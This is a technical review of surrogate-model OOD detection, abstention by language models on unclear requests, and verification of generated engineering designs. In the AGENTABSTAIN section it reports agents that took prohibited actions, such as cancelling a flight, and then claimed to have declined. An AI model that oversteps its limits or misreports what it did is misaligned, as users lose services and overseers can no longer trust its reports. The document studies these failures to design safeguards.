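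They tested four warning scores. *Zero-deviation* measures how far from zero the model's extra outputs are, after training the model to bring them to zero. *Self-consistency* runs the finished design backwards through the model and compares the predicted performance with the target. *Flow-matching loss* calculates the model's training loss on the new design, and *ensemble variance* measures disagreement among five models. Results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random OOD target gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two rows come from separate tests with 1,000 targets of each kind.

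| OOD targets | Zero-deviation | Self-consistency | Flow-matching loss | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustor, near the data | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Aerofoil, near the data | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Aerofoil, negative drag | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Aerofoil, drag too low for the lift | 0.988 | 0.897 | 0.763 | 0.826 |

On combustors, even the best score ranked one in four pairs of familiar and OOD targets in the wrong order. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores of equal width for both groups, a threshold that stopped 5% of familiar targets would miss about 75% of the OOD combustor targets and 20% of the OOD aerofoil targets. Targets farther from the data were much easier to detect. In a separate comparison on combustors, the AUC of zero-deviation rose from 0.77 for targets near the data to 0.99 for those at least 15% of the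 range away.

Ensemble variance was best at detecting negative drag, which a range check would catch with almost no computation. It did much worse when lift and drag were each in range but impossible in combination, which is the same kind of problem as the 4 kN bracket. This is a fairly strong argument against using an ensemble as the only detector.

De Campos and colleagues also discarded the 20% of designs with the highest warning scores. For combustors, this reduced the mean error of the remaining designs by 27% with zero-deviation and 8% with ensemble variance. A perfect ranking would have reduced it by 49%. For aerofoils, the reductions were 14% with zero-deviation and 18% with ensemble variance. They estimated these errors with another surrogate instead of new CFD runs, and zero-deviation works only with their type of model.

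### Why an optimiser finds the surrogate's mistakes

A familiar request can still lead to an unfamiliar design. *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model—Orchestrated Workflow* (Ito, Katagiri et al., 2026) describes a system at Honda in which an LLM prompts the user for how far each part of a car's front may move. The system then searches 500 candidates with a surrogate model that predicts leg injuries and, in the paper's example, returns 35 that meet all the limits. A detector that checked only the request would run once and would not examine the 500 candidates.

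An optimiser that picks the design with the lowest predicted stress tends to pick one whose stress the surrogate model has underestimated. Suppose 1,000 brackets all have the same true stress, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3%. The lowest prediction will be about 10% too low on average, even though the surrogate is usually accurate. The error can be larger in real searches, because surrogates are often least accurate at the edges of the design space, where there are few training cases.

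*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) found this effect in power modules, which switch large electric currents. The surrogate's predictions were most optimistic for the designs chosen for the lowest stress in the ceramic, with an error of about a quarter in the first round. Two rounds of extra simulations near the chosen designs removed most of the error. *HFORD* (2026) describes an "optimization illusion" in the design of tiny inductors for high-frequency chips, where the surrogate predicts that a design meets its target almost exactly but the full solver shows a large miss. This can happen even when the surrogate is accurate on held-out test data.

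Yang and colleagues' records show the same thing during a search. One agent's second wing had a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 18.30 and a CFD result of 16.04. Its third had a better prediction, 19.08, and a worse result, 15.74. At the lowest of three lift settings, a conventional optimiser searched with the surrogate alone and then sent its 32 best designs to CFD. In ten such searches, none of the 320 evaluations returned a valid score. (This doesn't mean that the wings were physically impossible, because the meshing program or a time limit may have been at fault.)

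Detectors can fail on these designs too. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which wings CFD would fail to evaluate. Their AUC was 0.65–0.71 on the original data but 0.41–0.75 on the optimisers' proposals, where some did worse than guessing. An operator should test a detector on designs from the actual optimiser, since a random sample of old designs can mislead.

A distance calculation takes far less time than a simulation, so a search can check every candidate. Fath Lipaei and colleagues limited the mean distance to the 20 nearest training designs throughout their search for glider wings. Of 16,384 geometries, 2,998 met this limit and the limits on lift, loads and stability at all three flight speeds. They selected 20 wings and only then simulated them, in 60 runs. The surrogate's mean normalised error was 0.0228, almost the same as on familiar test wings (0.0223) and well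 below the 0.0595 on a deliberately shifted test set. The optimiser doesn't seem to have exploited errors in the surrogate, but the limits were applied together, so it is unknown how much the distance limit contributed.

A design's operating conditions can also change during the search. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) deals with aircraft whose manoeuvres depend on their shape. It requires the surrogate to be valid at the operating points each candidate reaches in its manoeuvres, since a list fixed in advance could omit some of them.

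A surrogate can be too imprecise to choose between similar designs even when they are close to its training data. In *KPI-Conditioned Generative Design of Automotive Hood Inner Panels* (2026), the surrogate's test error for stress was 7.34%. For most panel families, its error was larger than the differences between designs, so its predictions could be verified for only a minority of designs.

### Running the full simulation instead of halting

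When a detector flags a design only because the surrogate may be wrong, the system can run the full simulation and continue without a human. Fan and colleagues do this with the optimised car. Their code calculates the share of training cars whose Mahalanobis distance is no greater than that of the new design. If the share is 60% or less, the system accepts the surrogate's prediction. Otherwise it runs CFD, and accepts the design if the surrogate and CFD drag values differ by no more than 2.5% and CFD confirms an improvement. If either test fails, the system simulates more designs nearby, retrains the surrogate and restarts the search. The 60% limit is cautious, since 40% of the training cars would exceed it.

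In the three tests on familiar car families, the system accepted two cars directly, and later CFD runs found errors of 1.04% and 0.03% in predicted drag. It flagged the third, an SUV. The surrogate had predicted a drag coefficient of 0.3389 for it, and CFD gave 0.3486, an error of 2.78%. After retraining and a new search, the error fell to 1.25% and the confirmed drag reduction rose from 4.36% to 7.96%. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the check misses a bad prediction.

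The system needed much more simulation for the unfamiliar sedan. Fan and colleagues ran CFD on 150 variants and used 120 of them to retrain the surrogate, which reduced its mean error on the 15 test variants from 14.88% to 1.84%. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. A physics solver starts from the surrogate's predicted airflow and corrects it in 10 or 15 steps, which improved accuracy on OOD aerofoils. A system that used this method would still need to check that the solver had converged.

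The CFD evaluations in *WingBench* averaged 30.4 processor-core hours each, while the surrogate took about a second. Sending 5% of 500 candidates to CFD would use 760 core-hours, or about two days on a 16-core machine. It usually takes less computing time to check the distance of every candidate, exclude or penalise the distant ones, and run CFD only on designs that the system is about to select.

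Full simulation can replace a halt only if the engineers have validated the solver for the case. The 4 kN, 250 mm bracket qualifies because it is a static problem within the approved range, and the engineers have checked the solver at the extremes of load and span. The system can run the solver and continue if the result passes the normal checks. The earlier request for 3 kN of cyclic load at 150 °C still has to go to an engineer because the company has no validated fatigue method.

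The simulation can also fail. In *WingBench*, 4,009 of 6,629 evaluation requests returned no score. Yang and colleagues changed one mesh setting for 1,913 wings that had failed at the meshing stage, and 605 then produced an acceptable mesh. An automated system could keep changing such settings until something ran, without anyone knowing whether the new settings were accurate enough. The approved range should therefore list the permitted solver settings and the number of retries, and the system should halt when it runs out of retries.

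## Detecting unclear or unsupported written requests

The checks on numbers, materials and shapes use fields that a language model extracts from the customer's request. If the request is unclear, the model will often fill in the fields anyway. Suppose a customer writes to the bracket company, "I need a pair of 6061-T6 brackets for a static shelf load of 3 kN, 180 mm span, 20 °C." Each bracket might have to carry 3 kN, or the two might share the load and carry 1.5 kN each. Both values are within the approved range, so a range check would pass either one. If the model extracts 1.5 kN and the customer meant 3 kN per bracket, each bracket will carry twice its design load.

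### Unclear requests and unfamiliar ones

Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, tested language models on requests about changes to aircraft wiring. They distinguish four kinds of request on which a model should abstain, which also apply to brackets:

| Request | Problem | Bracket example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | It fits more than one reading | "A pair of brackets for 3 kN" |
| Underspecified | It omits a detail that the system needs | No temperature |
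| Conflicting | Its details are incompatible | A span of 180 mm in the message and 220 mm on the sketch |
| Unmatched | It refers to something that isn't in the design data | "Same alloy as part B-114", when no such part exists |

All four can concern familiar subjects, whereas the beehive-scale request was unusual but complete. The cyclic-load request was clear about the job but needed a method the company had not validated. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes work on an e-commerce assistant, gives requests for unsupported functions a separate label, "missing capability".

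*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) recommends asking for clarification or abstaining when a request is ambiguous, and using tools, hedging or switching to a better model when the model lacks knowledge. For example, a model can look up the strength of titanium at 400 °C in a materials database, but it has to ask the customer whether two brackets share a load.

### Signals from the model's own output

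Token probability is the easiest signal to compute. The model builds its text from fragments called tokens, and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A low value suggests that the model could easily have written something else.

Using a threshold on token probability to catch wrong answers can fail completely when the answers are short. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often answered multiple-choice questions in two to five tokens, each with a probability above 0.999, even when the answer was wrong. No threshold can separate right from wrong answers if both score almost 1. An extracted load such as "3 kN" is just as short, so it may have the same problem.

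A long answer can have a low probability just because many other answers are equally good. If a clear request has 1,000 equally good and equally likely bracket designs, each has a probability of only 0.1%. It therefore makes more sense to measure uncertainty on the extracted fields, which should each have one correct value, than on the finished design.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. This works even when the supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the stated figure is generated text like the rest of the answer.

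Sampling takes more computation. The system gives the model the same request several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the semantic entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose the model extracts the shelf load ten times and returns 3 kN six times and 1.5 kN four times. The entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two groups, so the system should halt. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* gives a real example, in which a model with half a billion parameters chose D with a token entropy of zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.92 bits. This exceeded the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

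However, if all ten samples give 1.5 kN, the entropy is zero even though the request is still ambiguous. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out the same weakness for factual errors, where a model that repeats one wrong answer five times gets the lowest possible entropy.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", which semantic entropy treats as different answers even though the first implies the second. Similarly, "6061-T6" implies "6061 aluminium". Numerical fields are easier to group because code can convert 3 kN and 3,000 N to the same unit before comparing them.

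### Why ambiguity can make a model look certain

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared 16 uncertainty measures on five language models. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single correct answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it. For the last type, they counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification.

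Their score measures how much average quality improves when a system discards the most uncertain answers first. A score of 0 means the improvement is no better than from discarding answers at random, and 1 means the ranking is perfect. The table gives averages over the five models for four of the measures.

| Signal | One correct answer | Several acceptable answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
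|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Every signal became weaker when the questions had several acceptable answers, which made the models look too uncertain, or when some questions were ambiguous. The models looked too certain on ambiguous questions because they usually picked one reading and answered it consistently. They almost never asked for clarification. The score for stated confidence also varied a lot between models. On questions with one correct answer, it was 0.86 for GPT-4.1 but about 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.44 for Gemma-3-12B.

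Goloburda and colleagues used general-knowledge questions and left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the scores may not carry over to design requests or newer models. The mechanism probably does carry over, at least to any system that extracts one reading of a request and then measures only how consistently the model repeats it.

Asking a model directly about ambiguity helps. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity when asked only to answer. Adding retrieved documents made them less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The bracket assistant should therefore make a separate model call, before it retrieves any past designs, to list every reasonable reading of the customer's message. If two readings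 give different loads, ordinary code can enforce the halt.

The customer's reply can also help show why the model was uncertain. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compared uncertainty before and after clarification and found that it fell most for questions labelled as ambiguous and least for those where the model lacked knowledge. If the model's sampled responses about the bracket still disagree after the customer explains that each bracket carries 3 kN, the wording was probably not the main problem.

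### Distance from past requests

An embedding model is a text encoder that usually gives sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors. Code can then calculate the distance from a new request to the nearest past requests, as it does for brackets and cars. This should catch a request for a bicycle frame sent to the bracket assistant by mistake.

But distance measures how unusual a request is, and an unclear request can be ordinary. "A pair of brackets for 3 kN" may be close to dozens of past orders with the same flaw. A dangerous change, such as replacing "static" with "cyclic" or 3 kN with 30 kN, may also hardly move the vector because it alters only one word or number.

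A company can test an embedding detector before relying on it. It could change one critical word or number in each of 50 past requests, then compare how far the vectors move with the normal distances between requests. If the edited requests stay within the normal spread, the detector is useful only for misdirected or very odd messages.

### Checking a request against the design data

A different approach is to test whether the request identifies an item in the design records, without using the model's confidence. Shoaib and colleagues tried this on revisions to aircraft wiring. One revision can contain several unrelated changes, such as a new pin assignment, a different wire gauge and a replaced unit, and an engineer may want to know what else just one of them affects.

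In this system, ordinary code compares the designs before and after the revision and lists every change. A language model reads the request and either selects the changes it refers to or abstains. Code then follows the connections from the selected changes to other components, wires, requirements and tests, up to three steps away. If the model selects the wrong change, the error is silent, and the engineer gets a well-formed impact report about something they didn't ask about.

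The test has 168 synthetic scenarios. In 144 of them, the request refers to one or more changes in the list, which has 4, 16 or 64 changes (48 scenarios for each length). In the other 24, the model should abstain, with six scenarios for each kind of unclear request. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three small models that a company can run on its own computers, each answered every scenario once.

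The evidence rule works as follows:

1. Code collects the text in each change's record, such as component identifiers, names, aliases, and old and new values. It leaves out the serial identifier of the change itself.
2. It puts the text into a standard format and keeps only strings that appear in no other change's record.
3. It searches the request for these strings. A change has support if the request contains at least one of its strings in full.
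4. If none of the changes selected by the model has support, the system abstains. If at least one has support, the model's whole selection goes through, including any unsupported changes.

Shoaib and colleagues call the last step evidence-empty abstention. Suppose a revision moves a wire on connector J12, changes the gauge of wire W204 and replaces relay K3. A request that mentions "J12" supports the first change, as long as no other record contains "J12". A request about "the change that affects the cooling fan" supports none of them, even if the model correctly infers that K3 powers the fan.

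### What the evidence rule achieved

With the rule, all three models had the same result on the 24 unclear requests. An unsafe report here is one the system issues when it should have abstained.

| Model | Correct abstentions | Unsafe reports | Coverage of answerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 → 16 | 10 → 4 | 83.3% → 67.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0 → 16 | 20 → 4 | 99.3% → 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0 → 16 | 20 → 4 | 86.8% → 59.7% |

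The validation code rejected the remaining four outputs for each model as unusable. Shoaib and colleagues don't count these as correct abstentions, because the model didn't decline the request. They also warn against turning an abstention or a rejected output into an empty report, which an engineer could read as a finding that the change affects nothing.

Coverage fell by 16.0 percentage points for Qwen, 25.0 for Llama and 27.1 for Mistral, but most of the lost reports were wrong. On answerable requests, the rule stopped 23 reports from Qwen (six of them exactly correct), 36 from Llama (eight exactly correct) and 39 from Mistral (six exactly correct). It therefore stopped exactly correct selections on only about 4–6% of answerable requests.

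The rule also works without a language model, by selecting every change that has support. This version abstained correctly on 18 of the 24 unclear requests and covered 87.5% of the answerable ones. It selected exactly the right changes in all 96 general scenarios, but Shoaib and colleagues had written those requests to contain usable evidence.

On 12 requests that described a change through its connections, the language models had F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.64, while the rule alone scored zero. (F1 combines wrongly selected and missed changes, and 1 is perfect.) In the harder scenarios, 31 of the 130 unsupported selections were correct. Missing evidence is therefore a good reason to send a selection to an engineer, but it doesn't prove that the selection is wrong.

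Long lists made the models much less accurate. In the general scenarios, Qwen's F1 fell from 1.00 with four changes to 0.51 with 64. Shortening the list should help, but only if the right change stays on it.

### Why conflicting requests got through

After the system applied the evidence rule, all four remaining unsafe reports for each model came from the six conflicting requests. Under this rule, the system checks only for evidence that supports a selection, not evidence against it. Suppose an engineer asks for the impact of "the gauge change on relay K3", when the gauge change was on W204 and K3 was replaced. The string "K3" appears only in the relay's record, so it counts as evidence for the relay change, and the system issues a report even though the words "gauge change" contradict that selection.

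The version without a language model let all six conflicting requests through. Halting whenever a request supports two different changes would also stop legitimate requests, because some engineers ask about several changes at once. Shoaib and colleagues propose labelling each selection as supported, contradicted or unresolved, but they haven't built or tested a detector for contradictions.

Contradictions are easier to detect in bracket requests because most fields should have a single value. The model can extract every value the customer gives for the span, along with its source text, and code can halt if the values differ after unit conversion. This would catch a request that gives 180 mm in the message and 220 mm on the sketch. It would miss a conflict between different fields, such as a weight limit too low for any bracket that could carry the load. Finding that kind of conflict takes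 an engineering calculation.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for halts in design, but it is thin. The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The requests and wiring data are synthetic, and domain experts did not independently check them. Shoaib and colleagues also devised evidence-empty abstention after looking at the main results, so they may have unintentionally fitted it to these scenarios. Even if the 24 unclear requests were a random sample of real ones, four unsafe reports would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 37%. Larger models might make fewer mistakes before the rule applies, but the rule would still pass a conflicting selection that had support.

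### When several models agree

A system could ask three models and proceed if they agree. In the 48 harder answerable scenarios, all 18 changes that the three models selected unanimously were correct. Of the 91 changes that only one model selected, 18 (20%) were correct. The published totals imply that exactly two models selected another 29 changes, of which 15 were correct.

But those requests all had a correct answer. On the 24 unclear requests, a majority vote produced 13 unsafe reports. In each of those 13 cases, at least two models selected the same change when they should have selected none. That is fewer than the 20 from Llama or Mistral alone, but more than Qwen's 10.

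As with an ensemble of surrogates, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right if they share their mistakes. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 20% of requests. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of requests. Suppose instead that 10% of requests mislead every model and the remaining errors are independent. If each model is still wrong on 20% of requests overall, all three are wrong on about 10%.

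Models can make the same errors because developers train them on much of the same public text. Three models could all use titanium's room-temperature strength for a part that runs hot. An unclear sentence can also lead them to the same reading. Running one model three times is an even weaker check, because any gap in its training affects every run.

Xie and colleagues' results provide a rough check on whether larger models make independent errors. They used four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to label which e-commerce requests an agent should decline, and each was right about 88–90% of the time. If the errors were independent, all four would be wrong together on roughly one request in 10,000. When Xie and colleagues accepted only unanimous labels, precision was 96.2%, so nearly 4% of the accepted labels differed from the human labels. Some of the human labels may be mistaken, but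 the gap is so large that the models must share many of these disagreements. Using all four models also cost about 20 times as much as using the cheapest one, which had a precision of 90.5% alone.

For a bracket request, agreement between a model and a customer's drawing is better evidence that the model read the request correctly than agreement between two models, as long as the drawing came from a separate source. If another model generated the drawing from the same email, it may contain the same misreading.

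### Whether newer and larger models abstain better

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models that use tools on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks cover everyday jobs such as managing files, sending messages and booking travel, but not engineering design. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. For example, one task might name the patient whose record the agent should send, while the other leaves out the name.

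The pairs cover eight reasons to abstain. Five are detectable before the agent starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, conflicting constraints, a high-stakes action without adequate justification, and tools that can't do the job. The other three emerge only during the work, when an essential tool fails, two sources disagree, or a tool result reveals a new risk.

Code checks whether the agent took an action it should have withheld, and another language model judges whether the agent's final message declined the task or asked for clarification. On tasks that ask only for information, the result depends on the final message. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

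| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both tasks in the pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

On average, the models failed to abstain correctly on about 41% of the tasks where they should have abstained. They also failed 19.4% of the tasks they should have completed. The rate of needless abstention is at most 19.4%, because that figure also includes attempts that failed because the agent used the tools incorrectly.

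Models struggled with conflicting instructions here too, completing about 90% of the consistent versions but abstaining on only 41% of the contradictory ones. They did best when they lacked a suitable tool, getting both tasks right in 67% of pairs.

Correct abstention rose across the generations tested by 13 percentage points for Claude and 22 for Gemini. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models completed more tasks but abstained correctly less often. Larger Claude models got both tasks in a pair right more often (49.7% of pairs for Haiku 4.5, 53.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 59.4% for Opus 4.7), although these models also belong to different generations. Within each model, success on one task of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. A good score for completing designs is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will stop when it should.

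The test predates Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models, so current rates may be higher. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and the paired score has a margin of error of about ±5.5 points, too wide to rank models with similar scores.

The models were no more cautious when a task called for an action that would change something. They declined 63% of these tasks and 62% of those that only asked for information. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of the tasks where they should have abstained, an agent gave a prohibited answer or took a prohibited action and then claimed to have declined. Some agents cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. A design agent could order aluminium before asking which alloy the customer wanted, so the system has to resolve unclear requests before it gives the agent access to an ordering tool.

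### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also directly train models to abstain. Xie and colleagues did this for two specialised agents that receive requests from another model in a live e-commerce assistant. The original agents often mapped requests onto the fields they had, even when none fit. When a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50, one agent searched for those words in customer tags because it had no fields for age or gender. The assistant then replied that it had found no such customers, giving no sign of the error.

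The team fine-tuned the agents on about 13,900 examples, including 1,086 in which the correct response was to abstain and give a category and a reason. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Just describing the categories in the prompt raised it to 70.5%.

Human experts then reviewed 2,000 real requests. When the trained agents abstained, they were right 93% of the time, but they abstained on only 70% of the requests where they should have. Training can therefore reduce the number of unclear requests that reach the record check, but the company still needs that check because a bracket assistant with the same rates would let through three in ten of the requests it should stop.

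## Checking the generated design before release

Suppose a customer asks for a 6061-T6 bracket to carry a static load of 3 kN over a span of 180 mm at 20 °C. The request is clear, within the approved range and similar to many past orders, so the system accepts it. But when the language model writes the load file for the solver, it enters 300 N, which is also within the approved range. The system then trims the bracket to save weight until the calculated peak stress reaches 120 MPa, leaving an arm 27 mm wide and 10 mm deep. Under the real 3 kN load, the calculated stress is 1,200 MPa, more than four times the alloy's yield strength.

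A check on the request can't catch a mistake the model makes afterwards, so the design needs its own checks. Most of the evidence on how well these work comes from chip design, where software can test a circuit before anyone builds it.

### What each check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The next tool can read the file | The values in the file |
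| Rule compliance | The design breaks none of the written rules | Anything without a rule |
| Simulation | The design works in the cases tested | Any untested case |
| Formal equivalence | The design matches a reference for every possible input | The reference |
| Physical limits | Calculated stress, timing or size is acceptable | The loads or material data behind the calculation |
| Independent recalculation | A second method gives a similar answer | Inputs that both methods share |

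Simulation can miss errors that a formal equivalence check can find. In chip design, a testbench is a program that feeds chosen inputs to a simulated circuit and checks the outputs. Suppose a model writes an adder but uses a bitwise OR where it needs a plus sign. The inputs 1 and 2 give 3 either way, so the circuit can pass a test that runs every line of its code. The inputs 1 and 1 would expose the error, because the OR gives 1. But testing all 2⁶⁴ combinations of two 32-bit inputs would take about 585 years at a billion per second. A formal equivalence checker instead analyses the logic of the circuit and a reference circuit, and either proves that they always agree or finds an input on which they differ.

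This requires a reference circuit. A company has one if the model is rewriting an existing design, but usually not if the design is new. Without one, engineers have to write down the properties the circuit must have and check that it has them.

A circuit's code can also have the right logic, compile and pass simulation, but still contain timing errors that make the manufactured chip fail (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026, *LLMs in Digital EDA*).

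For the bracket, an independent recalculation takes one line. If the arm is a solid rectangle fixed at one end, its peak bending stress is

*σ* = 6*FL* / (*bh*²)

where *F* is the load, *L* the span, *b* the width and *h* the depth. With 3,000 N the formula gives 1,200 MPa, ten times the solver's figure. It ignores holes and sharp corners, which raise the local stress, so the two figures will rarely match exactly, but they shouldn't differ by a factor of ten. The code has to take the load from the fields extracted from the request. If it read the load file, it would get 300 N again and agree with the solver.

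### Where the 44.2% figure comes from

Youngman and colleagues also report that 44.2% of circuit designs that passed their testbenches failed formal equivalence checking, but they don't name the model or the circuits. Jin, Huang and colleagues (July 2025) obtained this figure in *RealBench* by testing one model, GPT-4-Turbo, on the 50 small circuits in the RTLLM v2 benchmark, whose reference designs average 46 lines of code.

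Of the generated designs, 17.9% had syntax errors, 30.8% failed the testbench and 51.3% passed it. Only 28.6% of all designs also passed the formal check. Another 22.7% of all designs, or 44.2% of those that passed the testbench, weren't equivalent to the reference. The team sampled each task 20 times, so there were about 1,000 designs, but they covered only 50 different circuits.

Among designs that pass their testbenches, the share that fails a formal check varies widely between models. RealBench's own 60 modules are larger, and their testbenches run every line of the reference code. Of the GPT-4-Turbo designs that passed these testbenches, 53% failed the formal check, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 16% for DeepSeek-V3. For o1-preview the share was zero, but only eight of its designs had passed the testbenches. These shares are calculated from the published pass rates.

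Some of the designs counted in the 44.2% may also have been acceptable. Jin and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks describe circuits too briefly to define their intended behaviour. If a description leaves some behaviour open, a design can differ from the reference and still satisfy the request. The 44.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current system's tested designs are wrong, but it is good evidence that a testbench can miss many errors, even on small circuits. Later work still relies on testbenches. *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026), for example, uses them to score functional correctness on the same 60 modules.

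### Translating a circuit back into its specification

A round-trip check needs no reference circuit, because it compares the design with its own specification. Cassidy, Garreau and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating hallucinations and omissions in LLMs for invertible problems*, tested one at IBM. It works as follows:

1. An engineer specifies the circuit as a table, with a row for each combination of conditions and the output it should produce.
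2. A language model turns the table into Verilog, a hardware description language.
3. A second model call receives the Verilog and the column headings, but not the original rows, and reconstructs the table.
4. Someone compares the two tables and investigates any difference.

For example, the table for a switch that passes on one of four data inputs has one row for "disabled" and one for each of the four selections. If the generated code leaves out the fourth selection, the reconstructed table should lack that row. A testbench that tried only the first three selections would miss the error.

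The IBM team used the method on a router that passes data between a chip's cores. The router has 13 units and takes 1,500 to 2,000 lines of code. Seven models generated the circuit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reconstructed the tables for the 11 units that contain logic. The comparison caught all five functional errors that simulation had found, plus three that the testbenches had missed. In one of those three, Llama 4 had omitted several cases from an arbiter, the unit that decides which data goes first.

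Of the 13 mismatches, eight were real errors, four came from an output that the specification listed but the circuit didn't use, and one came from a faulty reconstruction. A system that halted on every mismatch would therefore have stopped five times on working logic, although an engineer might want to know about the unused output because it was a flaw in the specification.

The check missed another three functional errors because the original tables were incomplete. For example, one table didn't specify a signal's width, so the original and reconstructed tables matched even though the circuit failed in simulation. The check can also miss an error if the reconstruction happens to reverse it. Cassidy and colleagues recommend using different models for the two directions to make this less likely, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also checked its own circuit. The comparison isn't fully automatic yet, because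 equivalent tables can order their rows differently or use different abbreviations.

The same idea could work for the bracket. A separate model call would read the finished load file and report the load, span and alloy, and ordinary code would compare them with the fields extracted from the request. This should catch the 300 N load. For a structured file, a conventional parser would be better because it would read the number the same way every time.

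### A solver that judges what the model proposes

The French company CLEARSY is developing a stricter arrangement for railway data. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes its use for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which uses track data to supervise train speeds. In 2019, a high-speed train under ETCS supervision took a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. French investigators later recommended using formal-proof tools to evaluate how such data are validated.

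In CLEARSY's system, the language model Claude drafts rules, file parsers and track scenarios. It can read the database and propose changes through a logged interface, but it cannot write the authoritative rules or scenarios. A deterministic solver applies the rules, which are mathematical statements about the data. One rule requires balises (track beacons) in the same group and on the same track segment to be at least 5 m apart. If a scenario puts two such balises at 100 m and 103 m, the solver rejects it and identifies the pair. An engineer then reviews the result before anyone acts on it.

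For each rule, the solver returns OK, KO (a violation, with a counter-example) or NONE (the data contained nothing the rule applies to). In a test on data with planted errors, 42 rules produced 28 OKs, 7 KOs and 7 NONEs in about five minutes. Each KO matched a planted error.

A design system should return NONE, not a pass, when a rule finds nothing to check. Suppose a bracket drawing stores its holes under a field name that the edge-distance rule doesn't recognise. The rule finds no holes and therefore no violations, so a checker that can only return pass or fail would pass the drawing. If an engineer has marked the rule as mandatory, NONE should cause a halt.

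Lecomte and Germain are unusually open about how many rules their solver covers. They extracted 147 rules from the ETCS specifications, of which the solver can check 43 from its track model. The other 104 need information that the model lacks, such as how the train's onboard equipment behaves. The team has written 22 of the 43 checkable rules, or 15% of the 147, along with 60 in-house rules on consistency and engineering practice.

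There is still little evidence that the arrangement stops dangerous mistakes. On realistic data, the team has run only three rules on one database, and all three passed. In the main documented rejection, the railway simulator could not load a scenario that Claude had written in valid syntax but without the required checksums. That rejection was useful, but a missing checksum is much easier to detect than a wrong but plausible speed limit. Results from the human reviews are not yet available.

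In the blueprint for everyday use, a signalling engineer would ask for a change in ordinary language, the model would propose an edit, and the solver would recheck the affected rules before the engineer confirmed the edit. A log would record every proposal with the solver's result. Parts of this are still planned, including the tools that would let the model run the solver and explain its results.

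### What the A3D verifiers added

Language models can also check each other's work. In *A3D*, Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns slow parts of scientific programs into hardware accelerators, circuits dedicated to one calculation. They measured how each part of the system affects one step, which rewrites a force calculation from the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS so that a conventional tool can convert it into a circuit.

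| Setup | Runs passed | Pass rate | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 24 of 75 | 32.0% | $2.65 |
| Six specialised agents | 42 of 73 | 57.5% | $3.66 |
| Specialised agents with code-editing tools | 45 of 60 | 75.0% | $4.07 |
| The same, with verifiers | 29 of 30 | 96.7% | $7.33 |

A run passed if the code compiled, its outputs matched those recorded from the original program, and the conversion tool could produce a circuit from it. The output check was a simulation test, so passing didn't establish formal equivalence. Passing also didn't require the accelerator to meet any target for speed or size. When the full system later tried 1,080 hardware configurations for the same calculation, only 61 could be synthesised.

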